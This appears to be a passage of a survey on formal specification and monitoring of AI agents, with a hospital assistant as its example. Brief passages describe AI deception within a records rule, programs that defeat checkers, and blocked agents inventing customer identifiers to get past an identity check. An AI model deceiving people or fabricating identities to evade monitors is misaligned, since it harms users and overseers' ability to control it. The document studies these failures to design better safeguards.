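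Other definitions leave out intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's, and the receiver's reasonable response then benefits the sender. Applying this definition doesn't require determining what the sender intended, but it does require determining what the sender believes and what counts as a benefit to it. For a language model, "believes" is therefore a primitive predicate under either definition. The decision procedure still works, but its inputs come from experiments that can be wrong.

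### A rule about records

The hospital could avoid the question with a weaker rule that forbids the assistant to assert anything its records contradict. If R stands for everything in the records, the assistant may assert p only if R ∧ p is satisfiable. Checking this is decidable whenever the records and the assertions stay within a decidable fragment, and a lookup is enough if the records are a plain list of facts. For the check to run, the assistant would have to enter its claims in a structured form, as it does for doses, or a second program would have to extract them from its sentences and might misread some.

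The rule blocks "The scan was clear" whatever the assistant believes. It therefore also catches sincere misreports of a result that the hospital has recorded correctly, which a ban on lying would not cover. It would also block some harmless jokes. The rule removes the conflict between privacy and honesty when a daughter with no right to the record asks whether her father is dying. The assistant can decline to answer, which asserts nothing about him, even if she draws the wrong conclusion.

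A rule that assertions must not contradict the records still permits plenty of deception. The assistant can mislead by saying "His blood tests were normal" or by staying silent, since both are consistent with the records. If the hospital has no scan on file, the assistant can bluff that the scan was clear, because no record contradicts the claim. The hospital could stop bluffs by allowing only assertions that the records imply, but then the assistant could not pass on a reasonable guess, even labelled as one, unless the rule made an exception. The assistant can also repeat an entry that it has learned is wrong.

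Direct questions make the rule stronger. Smith and colleagues suggest asking a model follow-up questions and checking whether its replies are false. If the daughter asks whether any test was abnormal, the assistant can no longer mislead her with a true remark about blood tests. It has to say yes, refuse to answer, or break the rule. But if she already believes her father is well, she has little reason to ask.

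## Harm avoidance

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a program could obey the law. Instead of defining harm, they have the designer list conditions that a software agent must never disturb and others that it must restore before it finishes.

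### Conditions a planner can check

In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to free disk space. This constraint protects files that have no backup:

dont-disturb(BackedUp(f) ∨ Exists(f))

The formula covers every file f. A plan satisfies the constraint if every instance that was true at the start is still true after each step. Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. Deleting a file makes Exists(f) false, which violates the constraint if the file has no backup. The planner can then add a step that backs up the file first, or find another way to free space. The comparison is fast because its time grows only with the number of effects times the length of the constraint.

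These constraints override the user's orders. The weaker "restore" constraints apply only at the end of the plan and give way to orders. For example, an agent might have to recompress any files it has opened, unless the user's request makes that impossible.

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. The designer must list every fact that each action changes and every condition worth protecting. If the constraint above is the only protection listed, the agent may overwrite a file with nonsense, because the file would still exist.

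### Worse off than otherwise

A definition of harm would spare the designer from listing every protected condition. Most philosophers who define harm start from the counterfactual comparative account, by which an action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a number. They compare the action a with a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If a led to outcome y, the harm is

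Σ P(ā would have led to y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

The sum runs over all outcomes y\*, and U(y) is the utility of y, a number for how good y is for the person. Only outcomes better than the actual one add to the harm. The expected harm of a is the average harm over the outcomes that a might have.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. If a patient's reaction to treatment 2 is unrelated to whether they would have recovered untreated, the results for 100 patients are as follows:

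| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Recover either way | 50 | 40 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments have a recovery rate of 80 per cent. With a utility of 1 for recovery and 0 for death, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and treatment 2 of 0.1. Treatment 2 also has a larger expected benefit, 0.4 against 0.3, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. An assistant that maximises recovery ranks them equally, but one that subtracts an extra penalty for harm ranks treatment 1 higher. Richens and colleagues say doctors also prefer treatment 1.

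A limit on the death rate cannot express this preference. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's objective depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, then under mild conditions there is some change in the environment that leads the agent to do needless harm.

As with the alerts for deteriorating patients, a trial cannot determine the expected harm. The recovery rates here are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2. A cautious hospital could use the upper limit, but that limit is the same for both treatments.

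### Harm as falling below a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a structural causal model with a special outcome variable, a utility for each outcome and a default utility, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if

1. the utility of the outcome is below the default, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

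Under the usual test for causation, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Joseph Halpern's definition of actual causation is broader because it allows some other variables to be held at their actual values while we change the action and check whether the outcome changes. It also requires that a cause have no superfluous parts. Beckers and colleagues call a harm strict if the alternative action would not actually have led to a worse outcome.

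The two accounts disagree on several standard cases:

| Case | Counterfactual comparative account | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A heart attack kills Batman just before a cannonball would have | No harm | Strict harm |
| A customer in the US decides not to tip a waiter | Harm | Strict harm |
| A customer does the same where nobody expects tips | Harm | No harm |
| A self-driving car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | No harm | Harm, but not strict |

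Batman is no worse off for the heart attack, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. The heart attack still caused his death, because he lives if we remove it and hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a second version of their measure, which ignores any effect an action has through chosen intermediate events.

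The waiter example illustrates the difference between harming people and failing to help them. Beckers and colleagues set the waiter's default utility to that of getting a tip in the US, and to that of getting no tip where tipping is unusual. Richens and colleagues can make the same distinction by changing the default action. Both approaches require someone to tell the program what the waiter could expect.

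In the last case, the car swerves into a fence and mildly injures its driver, Bob. If the car had done nothing, it would have hit a stationary vehicle and injured him severely. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. The harm isn't strict, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered to safety. If the model includes that third option, the harm is strict. Whether the harm is strict therefore depends on which options the designer includes.

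No formula settles all such cases. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from Bob and thereby stops another thief from stealing two, and someone who shoots Bob to save him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal equations, but many people think only the first thief harmed Bob. Richens and colleagues therefore use a different version of their measure for each story. A program given only the equations cannot determine which version to use.

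They also give a counterexample to the rival definition. An officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot him instead. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not shoot, so the officer's decision caused the death and counts as harm, though most people would say the officer could not have helped.

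Whether a treatment counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares two treatments with each other and finds that treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and treatment 2 harms 20 per cent. The 16 per cent die after treatment 1 but would have survived with treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues reply that treatment 1 is merely less effective for those patients, and that medicine normally measures harm against no treatment. A hospital could defend either convention, but it has to choose one before a program can check for harm.

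### Deciding whether an action did harm

Once the hospital has a finite causal model, the utilities and the default, it is decidable whether an action harmed someone in a given situation, because a program can try every alternative action and every set of variables to hold fixed. With n variables, there are up to 2ⁿ such sets.

There is probably no fast method for all cases. Halpern proved in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) that deciding actual causation is complete for DP, the class of questions that combine an NP question with a coNP question. The NP part is to find variables that reveal the dependence when held fixed, and the coNP part is to confirm that the cause has no superfluous parts. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding harm is DP-complete too. Small changes in the definition of causation matter:

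| Definition or restriction | Complexity of deciding causation |
|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl's original definition | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP |
| Their updated definition | D₂ᵖ-complete, harder still |
| Halpern's modified definition | DP-complete |
| The modified definition, for a single event as the cause | NP-complete |
| The modified definition, in fault trees | Polynomial time |

Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved the result for the updated definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) gives the single-event result and uses programs that test propositional formulas to do the search. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves the last result for fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of parts combine into the failure of a whole system. If the hospital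 uses only the but-for test, the running time is polynomial in the number of alternative actions.

Beckers and colleagues expect models of harm to be small enough for exhaustive search. Richens and colleagues doubt this, because even a simple model of drug doses has infinitely many doses and outcomes. They instead derive a formula for expected harm in a common type of dose model. The formula contains exponentials, so the safest way to compare it with a limit is to allow a tolerance.

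A program can also check whether any available option satisfies a rule against all harm. Suppose two patients have taken the same poison, and the hospital has one dose of the antidote. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, if survival is the default for both patients, giving the dose to either one harms the other, and giving it to neither harms both. The rule "harm no one" then forbids every option the assistant has. If the hospital instead measures harm against doing nothing, the rule permits every option, including leaving both patients to die.

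### Larger models

These results assume a fixed period, a fixed list of people and a fixed list of outcomes. Removing these limits has different effects.

A planner may never stop if there is no limit on the length of plans. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that rejecting harmful actions can make their planner search ever deeper for a safe plan, or fail to halt. Checking an existing assistant can remain decidable if the assistant and its surroundings have finitely many states. As with noninterference, a program can compare two copies of the system with the same chance events, one with the assistant's actions and one with the default actions, and check whether the patient is ever worse off in the first. This method applies only the but-for test, and finitely many states must be enough to record how well off the patient is.

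A causal model needs variables for each person, so a rule for hospitals of every size requires quantifiers. Weld and Etzioni point out that checking whether ordinary constraints with quantifiers are consistent is undecidable. Their own constraints are always consistent, because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. However, a constraint stops protecting anyone for whom it is already false. Suppose the assistant must not disturb the condition that no allergic patient is on penicillin. If a nurse has already put an allergic patient on penicillin by mistake, the constraint allows the assistant to pass on an instruction to give that patient more. The planner also cannot protect people whom the record does not name.

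**Totals.** Adding up harm over an unlimited number of people can make satisfiability undecidable, as adding up doses can. For a fixed list of people, the sum is easy to calculate but may not be the right measure. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. People would object more if the 1,000 all came from one poor minority than if they were selected at random. The proposed remedy adds a penalty when the average harm in some group exceeds the overall average by a set amount. The designer has to list the groups in advance.

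Beckers and colleagues also suggest weighting probabilities as people do, which can mean treating very small ones as zero. In their example, driving at the speed limit instead of 80 per cent of it adds a one in two million risk of death per trip, and most drivers ignore this. A rule that also ignores it will overlook about ten deaths in every 20 million trips. Because the method weights each possible situation separately, a designer could also make any risk count as zero by dividing it into enough unlikely situations. Neither problem affects decidability, but both are good reasons not to use such weights in a safety rule.

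**Outcomes.** If the only listed outcomes are survival and death, a treatment that paralyses a patient counts as a success. Longer lists help, but they differ on what counts as harm. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for detecting unsafe behaviour by AI agents, includes inaction and missed opportunities. Beckers and colleagues count these as harm only if the person could expect help. The later *AgentDoG2* (2026) has eleven categories and requires evidence. Emotional harm, for example, requires documented distress or a documented effect on the wellbeing or dignity of an identifiable person. A program applying this rule would miss emotional harm to a patient whose suffering nobody documented.

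The causal model can also be wrong. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to the AI's internal model, so if an assistant believes that penicillin is safe for everyone, the expected harm of giving penicillin is zero by that measure.

### Young's impossibility argument

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no list or definition can ever be complete. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain we are, before reading any rules, whether a state is harmful. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young argues as follows:

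1. There is a true classification O of states as harmful or harmless, and it is external to the specification.
2. Because O is external, it contains information that the specification lacks.
3. A complete specification would determine O, so I(O; I) would equal H(O).
4. Therefore I(O; I) < H(O), and no specification is complete.

Young suggests measuring how much of the information in people's labels the system's predictions miss. If the labels for 1,000 triage cases have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the predictions capture 0.4 bits, 0.4 bits are missing.

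The first premise is plausible for harm in the ordinary sense, because whether an instruction causes a patient pain depends on the patient, not on what the hospital writes. The premise is false for some legal definitions, where the text determines what counts as harm.

The second premise does not follow from the first. A ward roster is external to the filter that protects records, but the hospital can copy the whole roster into the filter. The maximum dose of a drug is external too, and a specification can state it exactly. The conclusion also fails if every state in a domain is harmless, because H(O) is then zero and I(O; I) cannot be less than zero. If "external" instead means "not determined by the specification", the second premise is true by definition, but then Young has to show that harm is external in this stronger sense.

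Young's second argument is better. People mean different things by "harm", including injury, distress and financial loss, and Young calls the uncertainty over these meanings semantic entropy. Young conjectures that as long as this entropy is above zero, no formal system can guarantee that its classification of harm matches the true one. The philosopher Ben Bradley has similarly called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that other notions should replace. Such disagreement makes a complete definition unlikely, though it doesn't prove one impossible.

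A safety rule can sometimes work without a complete definition of harm. The hospital could forbid any action that is harmful in at least one of the listed senses. This would block some acceptable actions, but the assistant would do no harm in those senses. The method fails in Young's triage example, where a system can treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries. Each choice is harmful under a different view of harm, so the rule would forbid both.

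This argument is not about decidability. It doesn't involve algorithms or the grammar of a language, and if it worked, it would apply equally to a list in propositional logic, a rule in an undecidable logic and a page of English. Young compares the limit to the halting problem and claims that proving a set of rules complete would require solving that problem for the real world, but gives no reduction. In another of Young's examples, a robot obeys all its rules but causes psychological harm, which the rules don't cover. This could happen even if checking the rules were decidable.

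In a later abstract, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) repeats that any specification of harm is incomplete and proposes physical limits on what a system can do, which hold regardless of its software's state.

### Dose limits and exclusion zones

Limits of this kind replace harm with something that a program or machine can measure. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own thresholds: over a billion in economic damage, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based these figures partly on New York's RAISE Act and a British risk assessment, both of which count the damage from a single incident.

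Here are four such rules for the hospital, all easy to check against a log:

| Rule | What it prevents | A harmful act that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on at most 4,000 mg of paracetamol per patient in 24 hours | Ordinary overdoses | Passing on 4,000 mg a day for a patient with a failing liver |
| Keep the delivery robot at least a metre from every bed | Collisions with patients in bed | Parking the robot across the ward door in an emergency |
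| Never delete a record that has no backup | Loss of the whole record | Replacing its contents with another patient's |
| Cause no incident with more than 100 deaths | The largest disasters | Causing ten incidents with 90 deaths each |

The first rule is linear. The second compares squared distances, (x − a)² + (y − b)² ≥ 1 for a robot at (x, y) and a bed at (a, b), so Tarski's procedure covers it. A filter or a physical barrier can enforce both rules without a definition of harm. But the robot rule has the same weakness as the instructions given to Weld and Etzioni's hypothetical construction robot, which fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

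A causal model can help choose the number in such a rule. Richens and colleagues use trial data on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day, and a heavy penalty for harm lowers the best dose to 17.3 mg. They estimate that a lower dose can avoid 90 per cent of the expected harm while losing 2 per cent of the benefit. A hospital could adopt a lower limit on this basis and enforce it without the causal model. But the model measures only the severity of symptoms, so it leaves out side effects.

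An assistant that does nothing satisfies all four rules but leaves its patients without pain relief. The hospital therefore also needs to specify duties, which may conflict with the limits. For example, a duty to offer pain relief can conflict with the paracetamol limit.

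## Options when a rule does not fit a decidable logic

Suppose the hospital lets its assistant carry out an instruction about a patient only if the sender holds the authority of that patient's consultant, either directly or through a chain of delegations. A program can check one instruction against the roster. But few decidable logics can define chains of any length, so it is harder to check whether the rule is consistent with the hospital's other rules, whoever works there. The hospital has five options:

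| Option | Applied to delegation | What the hospital gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger, simpler rule | Accept only direct delegation by the consultant | A check that always finishes and also covers the original rule | Instructions from people authorised through someone else |
| A bound | Accept at most three links, or check only hospitals with up to 50 staff | A check that always finishes | Longer chains, or any assurance about larger hospitals |
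| A monitor | Follow the chain whenever an instruction arrives | No unauthorised instruction goes through if the roster is right | Any assurance that the assistant will do its job |
| "Don't know" as a verdict | Run only software that a checker can approve | Every approval is correct | Some software that obeys the rule |
| A certificate | Prove a claim about all rosters in an undecidable logic | Hospitals of every size and chains of any length | Any assurance that someone will find a proof |

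### Simpler rules and bounds

The strictest version accepts instructions only from the consultant and from people to whom the consultant has delegated directly:

∀x ∀y (ActsFor(x, y) → Consultant(x, y) ∨ ∃z (Consultant(z, y) ∧ Delegates(z, x)))

One option is to replace the original rule with a stricter one: if the assistant carries out an instruction from x about patient y, then x is y's consultant or has authority directly from y's consultant. The negation of this formula belongs to the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, so an algorithm can decide whether other rules in that class imply it. An assistant that obeys the stricter rule also obeys the original, because a direct delegation is a chain with one link. An assistant that breaks the stricter rule may still obey the original, for instance by accepting an instruction from a nurse who got her authority from a registrar, who got it from the consultant.

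The hospital should change the rule rather than the definition of "authorised". Redefining the word as direct delegation throughout the specification would tighten the ban on unauthorised instructions, but it would also weaken any duty to carry out every authorised instruction, because fewer people could give one.

A limit of three links is also a stronger rule, but it turns fewer people away. A limit on the number of staff leaves the rule unchanged but restricts which hospitals the check covers. For 50 staff, a program can assign a propositional variable to each of the 2,500 possible delegations and test the resulting formula. The check will miss a conflict that arises only with 51 staff. When consistency is undecidable, no general method can calculate a large enough limit, because a program could then decide consistency by trying every hospital up to that size.

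Limiting a program's running time makes it decidable whether the program breaks a rule, though a checker that is always right may take almost as long to run as the program. For rules about physical quantities, the hospital can instead accept a small tolerance.

### Checking each instruction as it arrives

A monitor only has to deal with the current roster. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which checks an AI agent's actions against rules in Datalog, a database language of if–then rules. The definition of authority needs two:

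- Holds(x, y) if Consultant(x, y)
- Holds(z, y) if Holds(x, y) and Delegates(x, z)

A program applies these rules until they yield nothing new. With 2,000 staff and 10,000 patients, there are at most 20 million facts of the form Holds(x, y), so the program always stops. Datalog treats any fact that is neither given nor derived as false, so a person holds authority only if someone passed it on. First-order rules could not ensure this.

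Palumbo and colleagues use similar recursion to trace information. An email is tainted if it depends on untrusted input or on anything tainted, and FORGE blocks a tainted email to an outsider if it also depends on a secret. Evaluating a Datalog policy takes time polynomial in the number of recorded facts, but it is undecidable whether two recursive Datalog policies agree on every possible roster.

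*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language that makes it easy to see which rules a monitor can enforce. Each policy specifies the permitted sequences of tool calls, which are an agent's requests to other software, such as to send a message. Before each call, the monitor adds it to the history and blocks the call unless the resulting sequence is the beginning of a permitted one. This works for "never act on an unauthorised instruction" because each violation happens at a particular call, and blocking that call prevents it.

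Suppose the assistant must eventually carry out every authorised instruction. However many instructions are outstanding, the assistant could still carry them all out later, so every history is the beginning of a permitted sequence. The monitor therefore never has a reason to block anything, and an assistant that never carries out any instruction passes every check. Pérez-Acle cites a general result by Ray that a deterministic gate in front of an agent's tool calls can enforce a policy only if each violation happens at a definite moment (a "safety policy") and the gate can recognise which histories are still acceptable.

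A deadline determines exactly when the rule is violated, but blocking the assistant's calls cannot make it act. The hospital therefore also needs a fallback, such as forwarding the instruction to a nurse shortly before the deadline.

### Allowing "don't know"

Suppose the assistant also writes short programs that carry out batches of instructions, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each program may run. No algorithm can sort all such programs correctly. Pérez-Acle proves an admission theorem about what the gatekeeper can still do. Let P be the set of programs that obey the rule, and O the programs in P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper needs to admit a set A such that

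O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set A meets the condition. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, A only needs to be semi-decidable. This is because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form such a set, and an algorithm that recognises such a set can serve as the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper must admit every program that satisfies the rule, O equals P and the earlier impossibility results apply.

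The hospital can choose its obligations so that a simple list exists. For example, it could promise to admit any program that carries out instructions only through one approved routine, which checks the roster first. A checker can confirm this by reading the code if the programming language has no other way to act on an instruction. The gatekeeper may refuse programs that obey the rule in some other way. Similarly, the Linux kernel admits only extension programs that its verifier can prove safe.

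A simple list can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle classified every possible small finite-state model and compared the safe ones with a list of models that contain no forbidden operation. The list included 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and these usually misbehaved early. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. With 32 steps it missed 0.2 per cent, and with 128 or more it missed none at any program length.

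Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs written to defeat them, which get the checker's verdict and then do the opposite. The checker that ran the program for the full time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong at every limit tested. A good record on ordinary programs is therefore weak evidence that a checker will be right about programs from an AI system that has learned to get past it.

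The confidentiality rule compares a program's reports for two secrets. The test for this rule wrongly rejected up to 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, however long it ran. These programs publish the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so the two reports never match when the test stops.

### Demanding a proof

The hospital may want a guarantee that holds for every roster, for example that only clinicians ever hold a consultant's authority. Suppose that all consultants are clinicians and that clinicians delegate only to clinicians. The guarantee then follows by induction on the length of the delegation chain. The person at the start is a consultant and therefore a clinician. If everyone reached by n links is a clinician, so is everyone reached by n + 1 links, because a clinician delegated to them.

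First-order logic cannot define such chains, but Isabelle, Coq and Lean, programs for writing and checking proofs, use more expressive logics that can. No algorithm can decide which statements in these logics have proofs, but any written-out proof is finite, so a small program called the kernel can check it line by line.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one because no algorithm can calculate, for every statement, how long its shortest proof might be. If one existed, we could try every proof up to that length and so decide which statements have proofs, but that question is undecidable.

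Until recently, experts had to write most of these proofs by hand, as they did in Isabelle for the operating-system kernel seL4. The developers of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, have worked on it for about 20 years. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 reproved them all, taking about five minutes per lemma on average and 4.7 hours for the hardest. It also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean. People had already written the lemma statements, and the proof assistant's kernel checked every proof.

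In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report that their system EasyProver proved or refuted 597 of 600 statements from an industrial benchmark. They then built a harder test from working programs in the language Rust, where proofs have to deal with details such as numbers too large for their storage. EasyProver proved 1,054 of the 2,000 statements in this test, in at most 30 minutes each.

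Writing both the code and the proofs is harder still. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 43 software projects with fixed specifications. The best agent completed 27, and ten of the other 16 were not completed by any agent. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a single large proof that AI produced under a user's guidance.

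These results weaken one of the main arguments for decidable languages. Engineers rewrote Paxos to fit a decidable fragment so that an automatic solver would finish. If an AI system can prove the original version correct in an afternoon, there is less reason to rewrite it. The hospital doesn't have to trust the AI system, because the kernel rejects faulty proofs.

Decidable languages still have an advantage when a statement is false. EasyProver looks for proofs of both the statement and its negation but may find neither, whereas a decision procedure eventually gives an answer, often with a counterexample that shows what to fix. A monitor must answer before the assistant acts, so it cannot wait hours for a proof.

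Errors in the specification also matter more when proofs are easier to produce. Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. This revealed several errors that people had missed in manual review of the specifications and code. A specification that can be satisfied but states the wrong requirement would still pass this test.

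### From English rules to working policies

Hospitals write their rules in English, so someone has to translate them into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for AI agents and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were grammatical but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. A model trained for the task reached 34.2 per cent. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current error rates may be much lower, but a grammar check would still miss errors of meaning.

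In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, to turn the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop into rules for blocking tool calls. Simple checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the proposed airline rules and 13 per cent of the proposed shop rules. One rule was meant to make the agent identify the customer before doing anything else, but the translated version blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two needed to identify them. A much larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

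These checks find rules that cannot work, such as a rule that refers to information a tool doesn't receive, but they can miss rules that work and have the wrong meaning. In a separate test, a translated rule was weaker than the English one and allowed a calendar entry that an attacker wanted. Yu and colleagues also replay old conversations to see which actions the rules would have blocked. During development, this exposed a rule that would have blocked 95.9 per cent of the calls it governed in successful conversations.

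If the formula is in a decidable language, the hospital can also ask a solver for a case that the formula allows and show it to the people who wrote the English rule. For the delegation rule, the solver might return a case in which a nurse's authority comes from a registrar who has since left. The English rule doesn't settle whether that nurse is still authorised, so the hospital has to decide.

In the simulations, the translated rules cut the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop, while the agent completed at least as many tasks. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls, 116 instead of 353. In a simulated bank, the rules reduced the success rate of attacks from 46.5 per cent to zero, but they also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent.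 In one task, the agent had to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, and the rules blocked the genuine payment as well as the attacker's.

Yu and colleagues report that FORGE raised the success rate on six selected airline and shop tasks from 58 to 98 per cent. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which translates rules about the order of actions into first-order logic and runs an automatic solver while the model writes each tool call. With Agent-C, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's task completion rate also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, because Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted call instead of only blocking a forbidden one.

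Blocking unsafe actions, without doing anything else, can leave an agent unable to finish its task. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to this finding and to six of the field's eight other main claims.

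After the monitor refuses a nurse's instruction, the hospital's assistant might similarly attribute it to the consultant. The monitor should therefore take the sender's identity from the login system. The rules in NOMOS likewise use facts from tools and users but never the model's own claims.

### The case that formal verification is overrated

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that formal methods deserve a place among other safety methods but that their advocates promise too much. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and makes three arguments:

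- Models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. Treating their rounded numbers as exact real numbers would make the proof irrelevant to the actual system.
- A proof relative to a world model only moves the problem to the model. Researchers would do better to work out directly what could go wrong.
- Using AI to write verified software is a good idea, but it can't replace work on the safety of general AI systems. Explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and a simple loop can turn an AI tool into an agent.

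In a reply in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro agrees that verifying a transformer directly is unlikely to be practical. As in his proposal with Tegmark, he would instead require a proof about the model's output, so the model itself could be as large and opaque as its developers liked. He adds that every branch of engineering relies on simplified models of the world.

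In the post itself, Ammann answers the worry about long-term predictions with a two-controller design. An advanced system runs only while a simple backup could still bring everything to a safe state. The proof then has to cover only the next few steps, but the backup must work and the model must be accurate for those steps.

The 2026 results support the part of the programme that Hatfield-Dodds already liked, and suggest that verified software need not be slow. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that AI agents made existing programs faster and proved that the new versions behave like the old ones. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to translate a rule from English. Tasks that people can only describe by example, such as recognising a worried relative, have no existing program that could serve as the specification.

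The objection about world models still applies. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents continually estimate how far their learned model can be trusted, and treat rarely visited situations as unverified even if the model predicts they are safe. The paper is a research agenda and has no results yet.

The objection matters less for the delegation rule than for most rules about the physical world, because the hospital can decide that only delegations on the roster count, which makes the roster correct by definition. The hospital would still have to protect the roster from tampering and check who is logged in.
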